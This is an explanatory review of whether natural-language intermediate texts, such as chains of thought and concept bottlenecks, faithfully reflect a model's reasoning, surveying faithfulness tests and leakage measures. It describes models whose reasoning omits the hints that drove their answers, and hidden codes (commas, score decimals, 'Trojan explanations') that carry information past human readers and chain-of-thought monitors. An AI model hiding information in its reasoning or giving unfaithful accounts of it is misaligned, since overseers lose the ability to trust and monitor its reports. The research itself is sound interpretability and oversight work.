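# Natural-language latent explanations: do they make a model's reasoning legible or merely plausible?

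## What does it mean for a model's hidden variable to be a sentence?

A natural-language latent explanation is text that an AI system writes from its input and that a later part of the system uses to compute the output. It may be a list of named features, a summary, a series of reasoning steps, or a description of the system's own internal numbers. Engineers build systems this way partly because some problems are easier to solve in two steps, and partly because a person can read the intermediate text. Reading it may not show that person how the system works, because training usually rewards the text only for helping the next component reach the right result, and the text can help for reasons that have little to do with its meaning in English.

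The best-known case is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. AI developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) treat readability and faithfulness as separate conditions for monitoring to work. They also present evidence that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible.

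Researchers were using sentences as intermediate steps before today's reasoning models. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) gave a program four pictures that shared a visual concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and asked it whether a fifth picture showed the same concept. The program searched for an English description that fitted the four pictures, then scored the fifth against that description. It was right in 70% of test cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best methods that did not work through a description. Yet the descriptions it found rarely matched the true concept. Accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers supplied the true description, so the wording did matter, but a partial description, such as one that mentioned only a circle, was often good enough.

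### Tokens, activations and the missing middle

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes an activation, a long vector of numbers that represents the model's internal state at that point. The model uses the final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The activations hold the information the model computes with, but a person looking at them sees only numbers.

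Let x be the input, z the text in the middle and y the output. In a school arithmetic problem, x is the question, z the working and y the final number. Training sets often pair questions with correct answers but leave out the working, which makes z a latent, or hidden, variable that the model must fill in for itself. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, describe the chain of thought this way, with z as a rationale, a text of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) adds that such a variable is worth having when the direct step from x to y is harder to model than the step from x to z and the step from x and z to y.

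Most latent variables in machine learning are vectors or category numbers, which nobody expects to understand without further analysis. A sentence already has a meaning in English, so readers assume they know what z means. But z's effect on y depends on what the next component learned to do with it, which can differ from what the sentence says in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a system that translates activations into text and back. They acknowledge that nothing in their training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation it came from.

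### Two wirings

A system with a text in the middle can take one of two forms. In a strict bottleneck the input affects the output only through the text:

x → z → y, or p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z)

The first factor is the probability of writing the text z for the input x, and the second is the probability of the output y given that text. For any given z, a change in x makes no further difference to y. The alternative keeps a side path, a route from input to output that does not go through the text:

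x → z → y together with x → y, or p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

An ordinary language model has the side path by default, since the question is still in view when the model writes its answer. That does not mean the model always uses it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, distinguish four causal patterns that can arise:

- a chain, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer
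- a common cause, in which the question produces both and the reasoning has no effect on the answer
- a full connection, in which the question and the reasoning both affect the answer
- isolation, in which neither does

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, relied on its written working in one task and hardly at all in another. On grade-school word problems, it behaved like a chain, and accuracy fell from 74% to 2% when the researchers put wrong numbers into its working. On long addition, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, as expected if the working and the answer had a common cause.

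*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) prevents the model from attending to the question while it writes the answer, but this does not completely close the side path. The model still has the activations at each word of the reasoning, which it computed while attending to the question, and these can hold information about x that the words do not. Deleting the question and rerunning the model on the reasoning text alone would close that route too. In the paper's experiments, this gave lower accuracy than blocking attention, which suggests, but does not prove, that the activations were carrying useful information.

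A strict bottleneck can also be trivial. Phan and colleagues mostly treat the answer as a fixed function of the rationale: if z ends with "The answer is (a)", then y is (a). Only the last sentence of z determines the answer, so the formula for the strict wiring holds whether or not the earlier steps helped produce that sentence.

### The architectures

Five families of systems put words between x and y. They differ in what the words are and in how much other information reaches y.

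A concept bottleneck predicts a set of named features and then computes its output from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical features, including bone spurs and narrowed joint space. People had labelled these features in the training data, so they are hidden only when the model is given a new x-ray. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), a language model writes the features as short phrases, and a second model scores how well each phrase fits the image.

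A free-text bottleneck replaces the fixed list with prose. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one language model summarises a student's past answers, and another predicts from the summary alone whether the student will get a new question right. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) also uses the term "bottleneck", but its classifier receives a numerical encoding of the image as well as a generated explanation of it, so information can bypass the explanation.

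Latent-variable chain of thought is the method of Phan and colleagues: the model learns to write reasoning steps that make the known answer likely.

Rationale-generating models give a text as the reason for a decision, either before or after making the decision. In one common design, a selector highlights part of a document and a predictor sees only the highlighted words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines this design in detail.

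In a natural language autoencoder, x is an activation. One model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in text, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The output y is a copy of x, as close as the text allows, rather than an answer to a question.

### Plausible, faithful, legible, sufficient

People often call a text in the middle "interpretable", and the word can cover at least four different properties.

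The most important distinction is between plausibility and faithfulness. A text is plausible if it convinces a human reader as a reason for the output. It is faithful if the reasons it gives did affect the output in the way it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been conflating the two. They point to systems with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations and produces a similar one for each decision. Such text will tend to be plausible, but nothing ensures that it describes what the system did. Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. They also conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the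 explanation was accurate would already understand the model and would not need one. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

Here, a text is legible if its ordinary meaning is the information the model uses. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, to mean only that a human can follow the reasoning, and scores it from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow). A text can therefore score 4 and still contain no information about the model's final output. Davies and Bearman note that the leading developers also define legibility in different ways, so their published scores are hard to compare.

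A text is sufficient if it contains enough information for the next component to do its job, whatever the words mean to a reader. This is a much weaker requirement than what Emmons and colleagues call coverage, which measures whether a human could reach the output from the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, base their criticism of autoencoders on the point that a sentence may pick out the right activation and still give a false account of what that activation does.

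A highlight can be plausible, sufficient and legible to the predictor but still unfaithful, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on highlights shows. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned that the word "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative. It has also learned to imitate the highlights that people choose, and people avoid citing a country as a reason, so it passes on the word "disappointed". The predictor interprets that word in its normal sense and outputs "negative". The highlight is unfaithful because it leaves out "Iran", the word that caused the decision. The text "the review mentions Iran" would be faithful, but few readers would accept it as a good reason.

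### The comma-counting classifier

A toy example shows the difference between these properties more clearly. Suppose a system uses two models to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The first receives the review and writes one sentence. The second receives only that sentence and gives the verdict, so the bottleneck is strict. For one review, the sentence is "the critic praises the acting" and the verdict is "positive", which is correct.

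Now suppose the second model has learned only to give a positive verdict when the sentence has no commas and a negative one otherwise. The first model has learned to get the verdict from the star rating at the end of the review, and to add a comma when the rating is low. For a bad review, it might write "the critic praises the acting, briefly". Changing "praises" to "mocks" in the first sentence would leave the verdict positive, but adding a comma anywhere would make it negative.

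The sentence is plausible, since praise for the acting is a good reason to call a review positive. It is sufficient, because a choice between two verdicts needs only one bit, which the presence or absence of a comma supplies. The classifier also reaches its answer only through the sentence. But the sentence is not legible, because the classifier uses only its punctuation. It is also not faithful, because the star rating determined the verdict, the commas encoded it, and the acting played no part. The critic may well have praised the acting, but that does not explain how the classifier reached its verdict.

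Ordinary training does not rule this out. If training rewards only correct verdicts, a comma code scores as well as an accurate summary. Developers add constraints to keep the text close to normal prose. *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, for example, reports that naive training made the generated explanations collapse, and it adds a penalty that keeps them close to the output of a frozen language model. Such constraints help prevent gibberish, but they still allow a comma code, because a sentence with an extra comma is close to normal prose.

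Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations, and one of their examples is a code that uses commas for one class and full stops for another. To look for traces of this in real systems, they took the highlights from three published select-and-predict methods and tried to guess each system's decision from little more than counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On film reviews, counts from the full text gave 51% accuracy, about chance, while counts from the highlights gave 58% for one method and 52% for another. On news articles in four categories, accuracy rose from 41% with the full text to between 43% and 48% with the highlights. These small gains show that the punctuation in the highlights carries some information about the decision, but not that the predictors used it. A selector that favours certain phrases would shift the comma count by accident.

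The example also shows a problem with a common definition of faithfulness. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers accepted a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. Wang and colleagues similarly define a chain of thought as faithful if the question influences the answer only through it. The comma-counting classifier meets both definitions. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the intuition behind these standards, that concepts should explain a prediction well because all information passes through them. That follows only if the concepts carry exactly the information their names describe. "Strict" is therefore a better word for a model in which all information passes through the text, and "faithful" can be reserved for whether the text is true.

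### Three questions for the evidence

Evidence about any of these systems has to address three questions. The first is whether the text produces the output and the reasons it gives are the real ones. The second is whether the text can carry information that a reader does not see, such as in its commas or in the choice between two synonyms. The third is how much a system loses when everything has to pass through words. Andreas and colleagues observe that "left of the circle" is easy to communicate, but the average colour saturation of five particular pixels is not. A system whose answer depends on those pixels has to lose some accuracy, use a path that bypasses the text, or encode the pixels in the text in a way that no reader would notice.

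## How can one test whether the text produces the answer?

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to check its text against. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful chains of thought, notes that researchers can only approximate such a record, for instance by planting a decisive cue in the question. They therefore change the text, the input or the model's weights and observe what happens to the answer.

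*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that these experiments can measure: causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the text, and explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text reflects how the model reached its decision. The comma-counting classifier has only the first property.

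### Damaging the text

The simplest experiment is to damage the text and ask for the answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways to a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- cutting the reasoning off after each sentence
- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there
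- replacing all the reasoning with rows of dots
- paraphrasing the beginning and letting the model continue

Researchers can test whether a model settled on its answer before finishing its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was using the reasoning. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

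The dots test whether reasoning helps only because extra tokens give the model more computation. Accuracy did not rise with dots, which counts against that explanation for this model. Paraphrasing the reasoning should leave the answer unchanged if the meaning matters and the phrasing does not, and accuracy did stay about the same.

An unchanged answer after damage to the text is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the mistake. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in correct solutions to arithmetic problems and read the models' continuations by hand. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and fixed it, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning any error. Only the silent recoveries are evidence of unfaithfulness. When the researchers added 101 to a number instead of 1, GPT-4 made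 more open corrections and fewer silent ones, but in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 most of the increase was in silent recoveries, a difference that a single recovery rate would not show.

Even a silent recovery need not be an attempt to deceive, because the question is still in view and the model may compute the right value again or already know the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests of this kind assume the model needs its reasoning. On the easiest science questions, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% with or without it. A model can also use reasoning it barely needs. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet damaging it changed many answers. Reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still correctly describe how the model got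 there.

A changed answer can also mislead, because the damage itself may disrupt the model. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) show that the result depends heavily on the replacement. They studied models that reason in activations instead of words. When they overwrote all of one model's reasoning steps with zeros, its answers changed 37% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random noise and 0.4% for average activations. The result with zeros suggests that the steps matter, but the other two suggest that they hardly do.

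### Swapping the text

Fluent text that the model wrote for a different input is a less disruptive replacement. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) took questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", changed Vulcan to Neptune, and generated reasoning for both versions. They could then show a model the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning, in which the two gods share similar roles. If the answer changes from no to yes, the replaced reasoning caused the change.

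This is causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that does not. Let x be the original input and x′ the changed one, with z and z′ the texts written for them. Y(x, z) is the answer the model gives when it sees input x and text z. Three comparisons matter:

- total effect: from Y(x, z) to Y(x′, z′), where input and text both change
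- direct effect: from Y(x, z) to Y(x′, z), where only the input changes
- indirect effect: from Y(x, z) to Y(x, z′), where only the text changes

Suppose a researcher tries this on 100 questions and counts how often the answer differs from the original one:

| | Text written for x | Text written for x′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Input x** | 0 | 10 |
| **Input x′** | not yet measured | 40 |

The total effect is 40 in 100 and the indirect effect is 10 in 100, so the new text alone produces a quarter as many changes as the new input and text together. The direct effect need not be the remaining 30, so the researcher has to fill the empty cell to measure it. If the count there is 30, the two effects add up to the total. If it is 40, the new input produces as many changes without the new text as with it, and the text's 10 changes are redundant. If it is only 5, at least 25 of the changes need both, perhaps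 because the model gives little weight to a text that does not match its question. The figure of 10 would then understate how much the text contributes in normal use.

Paul and colleagues measured the effects as losses in accuracy. For GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the indirect effect was 40 points and the direct effect was 22. On grade-school mathematics, they were 21 and 30. The relative influence of the text and the input can therefore vary by task for the same model.

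A large indirect effect shows that something in the text affects the answer, but not that its meaning does. The model may only be copying the conclusion from the last line of z′. The comma-counting classifier would get a perfect result, with no direct effect and an indirect effect equal to the total. Paraphrasing could reveal the problem if it changed the number of commas. It would not reveal a code based on which facts the text mentions, because a good paraphrase keeps the facts.

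### Planting a hint

To test whether a text discloses the causes of an answer, researchers need to know one of those causes already. In a design from Turpin and colleagues (2023), which Anthropic also used, they add a hint about the answer to the question. If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning does not mention it, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models with three hints: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, a line of metadata, and a pattern of black squares marking the answers. In every setting, the test classed at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. They argue that many of these texts were merely incomplete, since a short account cannot list every influence on a decision. When they let one model answer 16 times, the chance that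 at least one text mentioned the professor was close to 90%. More attempts barely raised the chance of a mention for the metadata or the squares. This supports their argument for the professor hint, although a user who reads only one answer gets no benefit from the other 15.

They also applied mediation analysis to reasoning that did not mention the hint, by placing reasoning written for the hinted question under the original question without the hint. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely for all three models on all three datasets. The text therefore affected the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards, but because it carried the hint's influence without naming the hint, a reader would still have the wrong idea of why the model answered as it did. The judge model used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of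 31%. They repeated some of their other comparisons on texts with no hint words, and those findings held.

### Changing the input

Researchers can edit ordinary words in the input to test explanations, just as they do with hints. In an example from Cheah and colleagues, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says the motive was to be helpful. Suppose that inserting "secretly" before "stayed" changes the model's answer to wanting to take credit. A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy. An explanation that still praised Jordan's generosity would not match the new answer or its cause.

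A test that looks only at inserted words that changed the answer gives a perfect score to a model that mentions every inserted word. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a measure that correlates, across a whole dataset, a word's influence on the answer with whether the explanation mentions it. A model that always or never mentions the word scores zero. A model could still try to raise its score by copying much of the question into its explanation, so they also track how many words the two share. A weakness that is harder to remove, noted by Parcalabescu and Frank, is that an inserted word can shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which then becomes the real reason for the new answer.

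A test should include edits that change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues used puzzles about which points in a network can be reached from a starting point, and changed one link so that the other option became correct. A small model trained to write out its reasoning switched to the new answer in 73% of the cases it had originally got right, compared with 0.3% for the same type of model trained to give only the answer. A model that keeps its old answer was probably relying on a shortcut. If it switches, it may have worked out the new answer, but the test does not show that it used the written steps to do so.

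### Removing a fact from the weights

A model may still retrieve a fact from its weights after the sentence stating it is deleted from the reasoning. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the fact from the weights. They split a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, they retrain a fresh copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely, using a KL penalty to keep other word probabilities close to the original model's. Then they ask the copy the question again, without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as a faithful account of what the model relied on.

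The method depends on removing one fact without doing wider damage. The researchers checked that the target sentence became less likely, that 95% to over 99% of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and that scores on a general knowledge exam moved by no more than 0.3 points. In 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, unlearning flagged more chains as faithful than adding mistakes did. For Llama-3-8B on elementary science questions, unlearning flagged 44% of chains as faithful and adding mistakes flagged 18%.

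An answer may stay the same because the unlearning missed the fact, because the model had another way to reach the answer, or because the stated reason was not the real one. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They also find that stronger unlearning changes more answers, with a correlation of 0.935, and take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. Stronger unlearning could also change more answers by damaging the model more, so their argument depends on the checks for such damage.

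The test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, and the final answer comes from a model that has written no reasoning. It therefore shows whether the answer depends on knowledge stated in the text, not whether writing the text produced the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that the test also cannot detect influences the text omits.

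### Asking an observer

Another approach is to give the text to an observer, human or machine, who tries to predict the model's output. Researchers call this simulatability. The observer can succeed without learning anything about the model's reasons, either by guessing from the question or because the text simply states the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for both. For each example they compute

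gain = correct(x, z) − correct(x)

where each term is 1 if the observer predicts the output and 0 otherwise. This removes what the observer could guess from the question. They then divide the examples into those where the observer can predict the output from the text alone, which they call leaking, and the rest. The final score is the plain average of the two groups' mean gains:

LAS = ½ (mean gain for leaking texts + mean gain for non-leaking texts)

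Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and have a mean gain of 0.30, while the other 10 don't leak it and have a mean gain of −0.10, meaning they made the observer perform worse on average. The ordinary average is 0.26, but the adjusted score is only 0.10 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

Leakage is also common in human explanations. Hase and colleagues estimate that it occurs in about 85% of those in a commonsense dataset and 97% of those in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can undo the correction. When 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. Skipping the correction is also risky. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examined a newer procedure in which a language model learns from a few explained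 examples and then predicts new outputs. When the class names were disguised, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class beat every real explanation method.

A high score shows that a text is informative about the output, but a text written after the decision can also be very informative. The score also depends on the observer, which in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has the same architecture as the model it predicts. An observer trained on the comma-counting classifier could learn to read the commas, which few people would do.

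### Do these tests measure only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most of these tests do not measure faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine the computation that produced them. Agreement between outputs, or self-consistency, is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because separate parts of a network could produce the answer and the explanation and still agree. When they ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely. They propose CC-SHAP, which they also call a measure of self-consistency. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns.

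*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests faithfulness by editing an explanation so that it supports a different answer, then showing it to the model in a new session. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model gives the new answer. But a model that accepts any reasoning in its prompt would pass every time, however it had reached its first answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is weaker when the text comes before the answer. The text is then an input to the step that writes the answer, so changing the text and checking whether the answer changes measures the text's causal effect on that step. Tutek and colleagues call this contextual faithfulness and agree that it leaves open whether the text reflects what is in the weights. The objection therefore undermines claims that a text accurately describes the model's reasons, but not claims that the answer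 depends on the text.

Intervening inside the model partly answers the objection, though the results can still be ambiguous. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes internal features that the reasoning and the prediction share. These accounted for 88% of the effect of all the features behind the prediction. But removing them had a similar effect when the model answered directly, so the model may not have needed the written reasoning to use them. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) instead accepts the label and proposes self-consistency as a training goal.

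Sun and colleagues trained small models to do better on one test and checked whether they improved on others. Training on the unlearning test raised scores on text-damaging tests in 47 of 55 cases. Training on one text-damaging test raised scores on another in only 96 of 144 cases. The tests are related, but a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

Researchers can also check the tests themselves on models whose reasons are known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit two copies of a model so that one treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other London. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good test should score each copy's own explanation above the other's, which guessing would do half the time. None of the seven tests they tried beat guessing across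 all tasks and models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, doing significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Tests with a simple pass or fail did especially badly, partly because a tie between the two explanations counts as a failure. The edits may explain some of the poor results. In a task about capital cities, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other less than half the time, which suggests that the edits had not fully worked.

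## Does predicting through named concepts make a prediction readable?

Zaman and Srivastava had to edit models to know which explanation was true, but researchers can check a concept bottleneck model more directly. Its text is a fixed list of concept names, each with a score, and people have recorded the correct values for a set of images. If the model gives "bone spurs" a score of 0.9, a researcher can check the recorded value to see if the x-ray shows any. The researcher can also change the score and see whether the output changes.

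The arthritis grader of Koh and colleagues has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the x-ray x into ten numbers, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f turns those numbers into a grade, ŷ = f(ĉ). The label predictor never receives the x-ray, so the bottleneck is strict. A second model identifies 200 species of bird from photographs by way of 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The researchers trained each model in three ways:

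- independent: g learns to predict the recorded concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the recorded concepts, so f meets g's predictions only after training
- sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions
- joint: g and f learn together, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error

The number λ sets how much the names matter. At zero, the joint model is an ordinary network that ignores them.

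| Training | X-ray grade, typical error (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on x-rays, where radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. On birds it lowered accuracy by between two and seven points. The bottleneck also gave some protection against shortcuts. When the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network got 63% wrong and the joint model 48%.

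The joint model's lead over the other two on birds may come partly from scores that no longer match their names. All three models use the same 112 names, but joint training can change what the scores stand for if that helps predict the species.

### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur can correct the score, and the label predictor will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with recorded ones. Two corrections per x-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

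Correcting a concept helps only if the label predictor uses the number as a measure of that concept. When the researchers set λ, the training weight on matching the named concepts, to 0.01 on the x-ray task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly worse. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values, but it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections.

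The researchers note that their results for birds are optimistic, because they gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, and assumed that experts make no mistakes. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities. A certain "yes" has infinite log-odds, so the researchers had to substitute a high value taken from the training data.

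### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose two photographs show birds with hooked beaks, a kestrel and an osprey, and the model scores "has a hooked beak" at 0.91 for the kestrel and 0.97 for the osprey. A reader takes both scores as a yes. Joint training can turn the difference between them into a signal:

1. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so the model's concept accuracy is perfect.
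2. The usual training penalty for giving the right answer a probability p is −ln p. That is 0.094 for the kestrel and 0.030 for the osprey, a difference of 0.064. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the lower score adds only 0.0006 to the total penalty.
3. If the other attributes leave the two species equally likely, the label predictor has to guess, at a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69. A rule such as "below 0.94 is a kestrel" removes most of that.
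4. Training therefore favours a concept predictor that keeps kestrels near 0.91 and ospreys near 0.97. In log-odds the scores are 2.3 and 3.5, which are easy to tell apart.

The second decimal place now conveys the class to the predictor, as the comma did in the comma-counting classifier. The concept's name is accurate, and concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But if a person raises the kestrel's beak score to a firm yes, which is correct, the prediction will change to osprey.

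Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for this effect in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training knee x-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck. One feature of a knee should not be enough to grade it well. A label predictor given the true value of a single concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single number named after a clinical concept contained most of the model's information about the grade.

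They concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. Their sequential models came much closer to the predictor with the true concept, but still beat it slightly for nine of the ten concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, show why sequential training can leak too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor to score "is 4" and "is 5", so the right answer was always no. A label predictor then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. It should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time.

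The concept predictor's score depends on how far an image lies from its boundary for 4s. Different digits lie at different distances, so the score carries information about which digit an image shows, even though the predictor had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. Any graded score similarly carries some information about how the data are arranged, whether or not training rewards it.

Missing concepts make the leak larger. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had named concepts for only two of them. Those two numbers have the same sign half the time, which determines the label, and otherwise the label depends on the third number. Knowing only the two signs therefore allows at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% because its two named scores each also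 contained information about the third number. Adding an unnamed slot for the missing concept did not reliably remove that information from the named scores.

### Putting a number on leakage

Researchers need a measure that concept accuracy does not supply. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two. Both use mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and entropy, H(b), which is the total uncertainty about b. For a concept i with true value cᵢ and predicted score ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage is

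CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

If the species has 2 bits of uncertainty, and a truly hooked beak resolves 0.3 of them while the score resolves 0.7, the leakage is 0.2. The interconcept leakage makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It is positive when the score for "hooked beak" reveals more about the score for "brown wings" than real beaks reveal about real wings.

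Two of their models predicted every concept and every label correctly on a set of synthetic images, so ordinary measures could not distinguish them. When true concepts replaced the predicted ones, one model matched a label predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 points short. The two models' leakage scores also differed clearly. Across eight dataset settings, concepts-task leakage correlated with the accuracy lost when true concepts were substituted, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it did not reach zero in models with graded scores.

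The subtraction in these formulas can hide a leak. If a score tracks its concept badly but carries other information about the label, it may still be no more informative about the label than the true concept, and CTL will then be zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring I(y; ĉ | c), the information the predicted concepts add about the label when all the true concepts are already known. This is harder to estimate. In their tests, mostly on synthetic data, the estimates usually fell when they reduced the leak, but some were negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

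### Making each score hold only its concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective. The objective requires zⱼ, the part of the model's internal state assigned to the concept cⱼ, to contain enough information to recover cⱼ, but it allows zⱼ to contain other information too, even the entire photograph.

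They add a third term to the objective, so that training minimises

label error + β · concept error + γ · Σⱼ I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

The new term is the information a component gives about the input once the true value of its concept is known. It is zero when all photographs of hooked beaks receive the same distribution of values. The researchers approximate it by penalising the squared distance from a fixed target, 3 for yes and −3 for no. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the kestrel and the osprey start at 2.3 and 3.5, the penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise obscures most of the remaining gap.

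To measure the effect, they left some known properties of the images out of the list of concepts. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's components removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with the strongest of three settings of γ.

| Images | Withheld information, ordinary | Withheld information, with penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, with penalty |
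|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Synthetic objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

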